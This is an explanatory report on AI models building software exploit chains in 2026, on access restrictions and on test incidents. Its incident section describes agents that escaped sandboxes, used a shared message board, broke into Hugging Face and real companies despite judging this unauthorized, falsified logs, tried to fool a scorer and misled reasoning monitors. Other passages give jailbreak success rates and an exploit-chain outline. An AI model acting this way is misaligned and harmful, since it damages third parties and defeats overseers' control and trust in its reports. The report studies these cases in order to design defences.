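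Wordfence's firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts against its paying customers alone. Ullrich (2026) reported on 20 July, in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, that requests to a network of honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) looked for the flaw but did not deliver a working exploit. watchTowr later counted more than 100 hostile administrator accounts on its own honeypots.

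Wiz found that several groups had broken into WordPress servers and installed backdoors, programs that let them return even after the owner installs the fix. It had not yet seen them steal data or move to other machines. Wordfence, which also repairs hacked sites, did not see the surge in break-ins that usually follows a serious flaw. It credits the forced updates, the cooperation with hosting companies and the early discovery. The full chain worked only on versions released since December 2025, so Kues's model found it before the problem could spread further.

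## Anthropic: five chains from an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models, developed the attacks over several months with an "unreleased, internal research model", whereas Hacktron, XBOW, Searchlight Cyber and Calif all used commercially available models. The red team ran the attacks in a laboratory and reported the flaws to the software's makers before publishing.

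### Five targets

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) lists what each attack does, what it needs and when the maker fixed the flaws. The fix date for Linux comes from a different report.

| Target | Effect | Condition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs the attacker's code outside every sandbox | The user opens a web page | 20 October, in Chrome 156 |
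| Safari | Lets a website read the user's data from other sites | The user opens a hostile page | 29 June, in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2 |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone and connects to it by USB | Anthropic says Google has fixed it; no public date |
| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | The server answers requests in HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol | April 2026 |
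| Linux | Runs commands as root | The server accepts multipath TCP connections | 5 October in the kernel, later or not yet in Linux distributions |

Only the Chrome and Linux attacks let an attacker run programs on the target. The Safari attack lets one website read what another shows the user, which browsers normally prevent. The attacker does not need to escape the browser's sandbox, because the user's email and bank account are already open inside it.

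*Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Android attack got past the lock screen of a Pixel 9. The attack would help a thief, but nobody could use it on thousands of phones at once. The Windows attack takes a server offline without giving the attacker any of its data.

Anthropic calls all five "attack chains", but The Hacker News lists only one flaw each for Windows and Linux, so those two may be single exploits with several stages.

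### Four steps through Chrome

The Chrome attack worked on an ordinary Mac with an unmodified copy of the browser. It opened the calculator within seconds of the page loading, and the user did not have to click on anything else. The model combined four flaws:

| Step | Location of the flaw | Boundary crossed | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V8, the script engine | The limits on what a page's script can do | Corrupting memory inside V8's sandbox |
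| 2 | Not named in press reports | V8's sandbox | Control of the renderer, the process that handles the page |
| 3 | CacheStorage, which stores web content for later use | The wall between the renderer and the browser process, for reading only | Knowing how the browser process's memory is laid out |
| 4 | FedCM, a sign-in feature | The renderer's process sandbox | Running code outside every sandbox |

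XBOW needed three flaws to cross the same two sandboxes. The additional flaw in Anthropic's chain, used in step 3, only revealed the memory layout that the last step needed. This flaw was a race condition, a mistake whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. The FedCM flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws that received CVE numbers and that Google had fixed by Chrome 156. This figure also appears in coverage of the report, but it is not the length of the chain. All 62 flaws had a critical or high severity rating, and 13 were sandbox escapes. If the other escapes fitted the earlier steps, an attacker with the same collection might have had several replacements for step 4, like the spare parts that XBOW prepared.

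Anthropic says that, until now, only a few specialist teams had joined several flaws into a working exploit. XBOW's August chain is only a partial exception, because XBOW is a specialist team and its researchers directed the agents. Anthropic's project would be new in that its model did most of this work alone.

### The Linux flaw and its patch gap

The Linux attack needs no login and no action by a user. The flaw had been in the kernel's networking code for about ten years. According to KIberblick's *Claude findet Root-Lücke im Linux-Netzwerkstack* (2026), a failed attempt drops one connection but does not crash the server, so an attacker can keep trying. In Anthropic's demonstration, the exploit took 48 minutes to find an address in the kernel's memory and another five to open a command shell.

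Multipath TCP (MPTCP) lets one connection use several network paths at once. Programs written in recent versions of the Go language turn it on by default when they accept connections, so an ordinary web service written in Go could be a target. Go's security team also warned that the flaw is "not specific to MPTCP", so systems that don't use it may be open to a similar attack.

The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that the kernel's CVE team scored the flaw at 9.8, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE scored it between 5.9 and 8.1. The CVSS formula behind the WordPress scores can explain most of this range. A flaw that lets an anonymous attacker take full control of a machine over the network scores 9.8 if the attack is easy and 8.1 if it is difficult. A difficult attack that only crashes the machine scores 5.9.

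Red Hat has published both lower figures. It considers crashes more likely than control, because reliable control requires manipulating the kernel's memory precisely. Anthropic says its exploit achieved control, but has withheld the code, so outsiders can't measure how often it works.

Kernel developers applied the fix on 5 October, according to the Russian report *Anthropic раскрыла критическую уязвимость в ядре Linux с root-эксплоитом* (2026). The Hacker News dates the patch to 15 October, but that is when the CVE entry appeared. Most servers get their kernel from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, which has to adopt the fix before those servers can receive it. As of 31 October, Debian had adopted it, but Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had not.

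Users of those two systems had therefore been waiting at least 26 days since the fix, and Anthropic's description of the attack had been public for the last four of those days. The flaws used in all five attacks had been fixed in the kernel's source code, as press reports said, but not on many of the servers running it. KIberblick knew of no real attacks at that point.

### How much the model did alone

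Anthropic says the work took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that Anthropic does not specify what a person did at each step.

Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, and the Linux fix credits the Anthropic researcher Xinyang Ge. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't list who found it, and The Hacker News found no public record for Android. Krčmář writes in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* that nobody outside the company has been shown to have repeated the tests.

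Google's release notes credit some of the fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". That wording presents Ge as the finder and the model as an assistant, nearly the opposite of Anthropic's description. But a credit line is meant to give recognition for a report, and it doesn't show how much time Ge spent on a chain. The credits are good evidence that the flaws were real and that Anthropic reported them.

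Anthropic's two phrases could describe very different projects. It would be fair to say that Kues had little involvement in the WordPress attack, but Kues's question about control of the server set the goal for the second half. An opening prompt can name only a product, or it can point to a suspicious component and suggest techniques. Experts can spend months building a harness before the model starts. And someone may have looked through dozens of Chrome flaws the model had found and picked four that seemed to fit together.

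The number of failed runs also matters. If one laboratory gets five chains from five projects and another gets five from 100, all without human help, both can truthfully say that their model built five chains alone. But an attacker using the second laboratory's model would pay for an average of 20 attempts per success.

A record that settled the question would need to include:

- every message a person sent during the work, with the time and what the model had achieved by then
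- the harness, including its standing instructions and any notes on Chrome, Linux or the other targets
- every run against those targets, including the failures, with its cost
- the decisions people made between runs, such as which flaws to pursue or combine
- the results of running each exploit on a clean machine that the model had not prepared

Hacktron has published part of such a record for its Discord chain, including the number of requests and the hours of human work. Even similar figures for each of Anthropic's chains would narrow the possible explanations.

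Publishing full transcripts would give attackers working exploits, which would be especially dangerous while Linux servers lacked the fix. An independent evaluator could read them in confidence instead. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says Anthropic was preparing to share other transcripts this way with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it discovered that an earlier search had missed some. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the Frontier Red Team, which built the five chains, so the team evidently keeps its transcripts. The missed transcripts are a reason to give an evaluator the whole collection instead of a selection.

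Other results make Anthropic's claim plausible. In April Anthropic reported that people without security expertise had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and received a working one by the next morning. In a later test, Anthropic gave the same model published fixes and had it write exploits for the flaws they corrected. It produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. For 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, where it had no source code, it built 8 full chains that raised an ordinary user's rights to SYSTEM, the highest level on Windows. But the fixes revealed where the flaws were, and both sets of results also come from Anthropic.

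Evidence from outside the company is more mixed. In *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026), the models started with a goal and an empty folder and found a Windows zero-day in 76 minutes, although McIntosh says the work still required "some human".

### Advice for defenders

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to require specialists in reverse engineering, who are scarce. Anthropic concludes from its test with published fixes that this bottleneck has largely gone. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

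This makes delay more dangerous for people who run servers. KIberblick advises them not to save kernel updates for a quarterly maintenance window. It also warns that updating a container (a package that holds a program and the files it needs) does not protect against the Linux flaw, because containers share the kernel of the machine they run on. The machine itself needs the update, and usually a restart. Switching off multipath TCP blocks the attack route Anthropic demonstrated but does not fix the flaw.

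Anthropic's answer for software makers is to let defenders use its models first. Since October it has also offered a free scanner to open-source projects, whose maintainers receive private reports but no access to the model. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, was one of the first to apply. The maintainer writes as pancake and looks after more than a million lines of code as a hobby. Two weeks after applying, pancake received 372 reports by email, each with a way to reproduce the flaw. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) reports finding no false alarms among them. By the time they arrived, pancake had fixed everything an OpenAI programme had found earlier in the year.

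The reports were good, but they left one person with 372 flaws to fix, in a project whose rules call for fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours.

### Who may use such models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access through Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and other important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed $100 million to fund their use of the model.

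Anthropic restricts its public models differently, with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk security work, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for permission to do some of this work. Todd reported on 7 October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that Anthropic had merged that programme and Project Glasswing into one system with three levels of access.

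OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Companies other than technology giants can also use such schemes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work in a new security team at the password-manager company 1Password, used both programmes for their paper *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*.

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders more time. A model that can build exploits helps both attackers and defenders, but a defender has to write a fix and get it installed, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

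The same argument supports blocking exploit work on public models. Limiting the release of the best model would achieve less if anyone could use Anthropic's cheaper models for similar work. Anthropic found that its public models can also build exploits when it switches off their safeguards.

A head start is useful only if the fixes arrive in time. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity could count only 217 fixes from the project after seven months, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The models don't solve this problem on their own. Mierczuk and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws and found that complete, harmless fixes were rare. Many left some attack routes open or changed how the program behaved.

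### Objections to restricted access

Legitimate researchers make requests that look just like an attacker's. The blocks therefore slow researchers down, while a determined user can sometimes get past them, as Hacktron did in July with its imitation of a contest exercise. McIntosh also tried the Windows search with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and says they need more help than the leading commercial models but "a lot less convincing". If blocks push researchers towards models without safeguards, the companies can't see how people use those models.

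Verification makes things easier for people who can show an employer or published work. It probably helps students, hobbyists and newcomers less, because they have little to show yet.

Restricted access also favours large firms. Google, Microsoft and Apple got Mythos Preview months before most of their smaller competitors could use anything similar. One defensible reason is that a flaw in Windows or Chrome endangers far more people than one in a little-known program. The Linux Foundation's membership and the free scanner spread some of the benefit to volunteers. But pancake could only wait for Anthropic's reports, while a Glasswing member could choose its own targets and ask follow-up questions. Access to the model behind the five chains is even more restricted, because Anthropic alone chooses its targets.

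The best-supported objection is that restrictions stop working once somebody publishes an equally capable model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the security firm AISLE had used small, freely available models to detect several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But AISLE had given those models the pieces of code containing the flaws, while Mythos Preview had apparently searched whole programs, so the comparison left out much of the difficulty.

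### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

By September, the evidence was much stronger. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Nobody can monitor people who run such a model on their own computers, or withdraw it from those who misuse it.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's success rate was 12%. Mythos Preview's was 14% if it also made 410 attempts, and the difference could easily be chance. In the spring, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the only model in ExploitBench that could reliably escape V8's sandbox. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 by early September, so Glasswing's head start over the general public lasted about five months.

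Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Even the lower rate would hardly slow an attacker, because at least one of three tries would succeed about 95% of the time if the tries were independent. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, although Hacktron's contest exercise shows that those safeguards have gaps too.

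Anthropic competes with Zhipu and would benefit from rules against powerful open-weight models, so outside tests are particularly useful. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, the model cheated and broke its instructions, so its apparent successes need strict checks. In McIntosh's search, a GLM model found the Windows zero-day without help, and most of the other open-weight models found it after a hint.

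Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. A volunteer who isn't in any access programme can now run a capable model if they can afford the computers. The release partly addresses the complaint about large firms, but it also weakens the protection that restricted access was meant to provide.

It is less clear how much harm has followed. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time for attackers to plan an attack and for others to discover and investigate it. Victims also rarely learn which model an attacker used, and if attackers run the model on their own computers, its maker has no record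 of what they did.

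## Models that reached real systems during cyber tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems while taking security tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those systems. Both companies had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so they could measure what the models could do. They relied on the test environment to keep the models off the internet.

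### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit an assigned flaw to capture a secret string, called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

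Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

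The agents began with passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to part of the company's computing infrastructure, and took four private code repositories and some internal data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

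Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, it said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. It had also contacted the FBI. OpenAI's staff began their own investigation only on 19 July, when an alert pointed them to agents inside OpenAI's network. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

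OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

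OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. It also removed the package service from the test environment and had locked away the research model by 23 July. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its keys. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

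### Anthropic's incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's announcement. A week later, it reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

All four incidents happened in test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Each task asked Claude to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach it.

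| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model reached | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | An outside party's machine and one person's private information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not get the flag from the practice target | The user database of a real company with almost the same name | Real, but part of the exercise |
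| Mythos 5 | It looked for a route to the target through the public internet | A security company's database, after 15 outside machines installed its malicious software | Simulated |
| Unreleased research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | An unrelated company's application and files | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 runs extracted several hundred rows of real data, and one run deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

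The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three original incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

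### Faulty tests, mistaken models and models that went on

The tests were partly to blame. Anthropic had not checked that the environment was sealed, and OpenAI had let supposedly isolated agents share a service. Both companies also gave agents tasks the agents couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it lost its target or failed to get the flag from it.

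A faulty test doesn't explain why agents kept going after they had left it. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused, one of them because it considered the attack "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part.

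OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the flags. The agents expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

Anthropic changed its explanation more. In July it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In a later assessment, it found biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

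The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as such during the incident. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model decided to publish the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted against the outside systems just as often. Telling the model bluntly that the host was live did stop it from using its original route. Anthropic did not find that the model was knowingly lying, and the company's tools for looking inside the model gave only weak hints of unspoken doubts.

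Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it wrongly assumed that the exercise included the site and hardly ever checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic added a business record confirming that the company was real, the model behaved much as before. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

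The research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic initially presented as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These experiments are limited because a replay starts from a transcript already full of hacking, which may push the model to continue. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, had six days at OpenAI and too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They warn that those agents made mistakes and may have been too charitable.

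### Why long exploit projects carry this risk

While an agent doing office work can treat a blocked connection as a reason to stop, an agent told to break into something may treat it as part of the puzzle. It also has the skills to get through, because the methods it uses to find flaws in a practice target work just as well on the software that confines it.

Long, unattended runs give a model more opportunities to reach real systems. Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The projects in earlier sections have similar conditions. Kues, for example, told the model to work on WordPress for at least six hours and came back later.

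Agents also learn to repeat behavior that earns a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during a training run behind its research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The same incentive can produce the faked exploits seen in controlled tests. Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards by training a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did.

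The six runs in Anthropic's first review amount to about one in 23,500 runs. A researcher who starts a few dozen sessions would probably never see such a case, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands should expect some. The rate differed greatly between tasks, and four of the six runs came from the task whose fictional company shared its name with a real one.

### Precautions and evidence that they help

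Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual cyber filters to follow a set of rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and check the configuration before every test.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
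- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions the test allows.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that leaves its scope.

Isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It also suits much exploit work because, as Heelan pointed out, a team can develop an exploit against its own copy of the target. OpenAI's experience shows that any service the agent can still reach is part of the boundary that contains it. OpenAI now puts high-risk code in separate virtual machines and restricts network access at two independent layers, so that an agent should need more than one flaw to get out.

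Stating the scope of a test in writing helps, but the effect fades. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than a claim that the model has no access, because that claim may turn out to be false. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. A rule at the top of a prompt could be thousands of actions old by the time it matters, so a harness should repeat it. Even a clear rule may fail, as in ExploitGym, where agents were told that only the assigned flaw counted but spent days trying to get around this.

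An agent also needs a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. When Anthropic gave the research model a command to end the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Adding such a command is probably the easiest precaution, though Anthropic tested it on only one incident.

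The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such monitors are effective because OpenAI's agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which led one of Anthropic's monitors to flag only about 1% of its actions. The same monitor flagged about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning. Monitors should therefore also judge actions without the reasoning. Anthropic says the new live monitors it built after the incidents to block escapes catch this behaviour reliably.

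A person can review risky actions only if the software flags them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter that denies dangerous actions and asks the user after three denials in a row. It would have denied 66% of the actions taken by Mythos 5 and 55% of those taken by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those taken by the research model, whose attack looked much like a normal exercise. The person must also act on the warning. OpenAI's staff saw the problem on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

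Reviewing logs afterwards lets a company find and warn the victims, but it cannot protect them. The logs may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, in what looked like small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so other teams have good reason to keep a second record where the agent can't reach it.

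Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it. In Anthropic's simulation of a broken hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models did so only in runs where they had written that the environment was fake, which was true in this simulation.

### Who is responsible

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the environment. OpenAI said its incident "should never have occurred". Neither statement settles who is legally liable.

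Hacking laws fit these cases poorly because they depend on a person's intent. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hacktron's researchers chose to enter live systems, but the staff who started these tests expected the agents to stay inside the test environment. The agents made the choice to access real systems, and the law does not treat an agent as a person who can be prosecuted.

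A negligence claim would fit better because it would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care. OpenAI's warnings in May and June and Anthropic's failure to check for an open connection would then matter a great deal. For Anthropic's incidents, a court might also have to divide the blame between the company that supplied a model without its usual filters and the firm that ran the environment.

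Companies that run such agents will now find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told organisations using agents that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Courts could also use the precautions that the laboratories have published as a standard for judging everyone else.

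On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face incident. Among other things, it would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That ability would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had known its agents were attacking, and OpenAI did not realize this until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

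Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for openness and for giving every defender broad access to AI. Hugging Face had used open-source models to investigate the attack before OpenAI contacted it. Fortune reported on 24 July that other AI executives wanted OpenAI to explain how the attack had happened. OpenAI published its full technical report a month later.

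## Pwn2Own 2026: how a contest scores chains, and what AI did to it

Pwn2Own is a public hacking contest in which researchers attack fully updated phones, browsers, servers and other products while the organiser's staff watch. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), is part of the security company Trend Micro. It buys flaws from researchers all year and passes them on to the software's makers. AI helped so many people prepare entries for the Berlin contest in May 2026 that ZDI could not fit them all in. ZDI limited who could enter the next contest, in Cork, Ireland, in October.

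### The rules that shape a chain

Zero Day Initiative's rules for Ireland set conditions that many working exploits would not meet:

- A contestant gets three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour.
- One command starts the whole exploit, and the contestant may not touch it again except to show that it worked.
- A contestant may use each flaw only once in the whole contest.
- Neither the maker of the product nor ZDI may already know about any of the flaws.
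- The winner must hand over the exploit and a paper that describes every flaw and the order in which the exploit uses them.

The time limit excludes slow attacks. Anthropic's Linux exploit took 53 minutes in its demonstration, so it would have needed an extension from the organiser. The single-command rule prevents a contestant from copying a password leaked by the first stage and typing it into the second. A team that has tested its stages only one at a time must still get them to run together before it can enter.

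Three attempts make up for some unreliability. An exploit that fails at random half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three tries. Retrying won't help if the exploit fails because the organiser's phone differs from the one the team practised on, and the team then has only the rest of its half hour to find the cause.

Under the single-use rule, a team that attacks both the Samsung Galaxy S26 and the Google Pixel 10 can't use the same Android flaw in both chains. Spare flaws can still save a chain, as they did with XBOW's Chrome chain, but a team can use each spare in only one entry.

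The paper must explain the techniques, list anything that affects whether the exploit works, and mark the faulty lines of code with the contestant's own comments. ZDI disqualifies any entry that lacks a paper. Without this rule, a team could win with an exploit it doesn't understand, and the product's maker would have to work out what to fix. Claude's self-contradictory explanation of the Discord exploit shows why a working demonstration isn't enough.

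The Ireland rules do not ban AI or require contestants to disclose whether they used it. They do require comments written by the contestant, which might limit what a model may write in the paper, but they set no explicit limit.

Pwn2Own sometimes pays for an incomplete chain. In Berlin, Zero Day Initiative offered $75,000 for taking over Chrome's renderer alone, $125,000 for also escaping the sandbox through a Windows kernel flaw, and $175,000 for escaping through a flaw in the sandbox itself. A team with only a renderer flaw could earn 43% of the top prize, which gives it less reason to keep the flaw secret while it searches for an escape.

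### Points and prize money

Each successful entry earns cash and points, and the contestant with the most points becomes Master of Pwn. The title comes with a bonus that ZDI values at about $25,000. In both contests, a target was worth one point for every $10,000 of its full prize.

A random draw decides who goes first. The first team to break into a target gets the full cash prize, and later teams get less. Dustin Childs (2026), ZDI's head of threat awareness, explains in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that later teams still earn full points, so that a team with a bad draw can win the title.

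*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the awards for the contest's last day, and several show how the scoring works in practice.

| Target and team | Full prize | Award | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SharePoint, DEVCORE | $100,000 and 10 points | $100,000 and 10 points | None |
| Windows 11, Viettel Cyber Security | $30,000 and 3 points | $7,500 and 3 points | Fifth round |
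| Red Hat Linux, Hyunwoo Kim | $20,000 and 2 points | $5,000 and 2 points | Fourth round |
| Red Hat Linux, Summoning Team | $20,000 and 2 points | $7,000 and 1.5 points | Somebody already knew one of the two flaws |
| Claude Code, Out Of Bounds | $40,000 and 4 points | $20,000 and 2 points | Somebody had already disclosed the flaw |

Kim earned less money for two new flaws than Summoning Team did for a pair that included one already known. Prize money therefore depends partly on luck in the draw, and points are a better measure of how much new work a team has shown.

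DEVCORE won in Berlin with 50.5 points and $505,000, or $10,000 per point. Each of its winning entries was apparently the first to succeed against its target and used no previously known flaw. Out Of Bounds, in third place, earned $95,750 for 12.75 points, or about $7,500 per point.

A contestant who withdraws an entry after the contest has started gets a penalty of half the points the entry could have earned. A remote attack on the Pixel 10 was worth 30 points in Ireland, so withdrawing it would have taken 15 points off a contestant's total. Ikotas Labs won there with 42.5 points, 30 of them from the Pixel, and would have finished on −2.5 if it had withdrawn that entry.

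The penalty stops teams from reserving places they may not use. But a team loses no points for a failed attempt, so one that discovers on the second day that its chain no longer works is better off going on stage and failing than withdrawing.

### When somebody already knows the flaw

An entry is a collision if it uses a flaw that the maker or ZDI already knows about. The maker's own staff may have found the flaw, another researcher may have reported it, or an earlier contestant may have used it. When two teams bring the same flaw, the draw determines whose entry is the collision.

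Collisions were common on new AI products in Berlin. The team Out Of Bounds attacked LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, using a flaw that another team had already shown. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Two* (2026) reports that Out Of Bounds still received $17,750 and part of the points.

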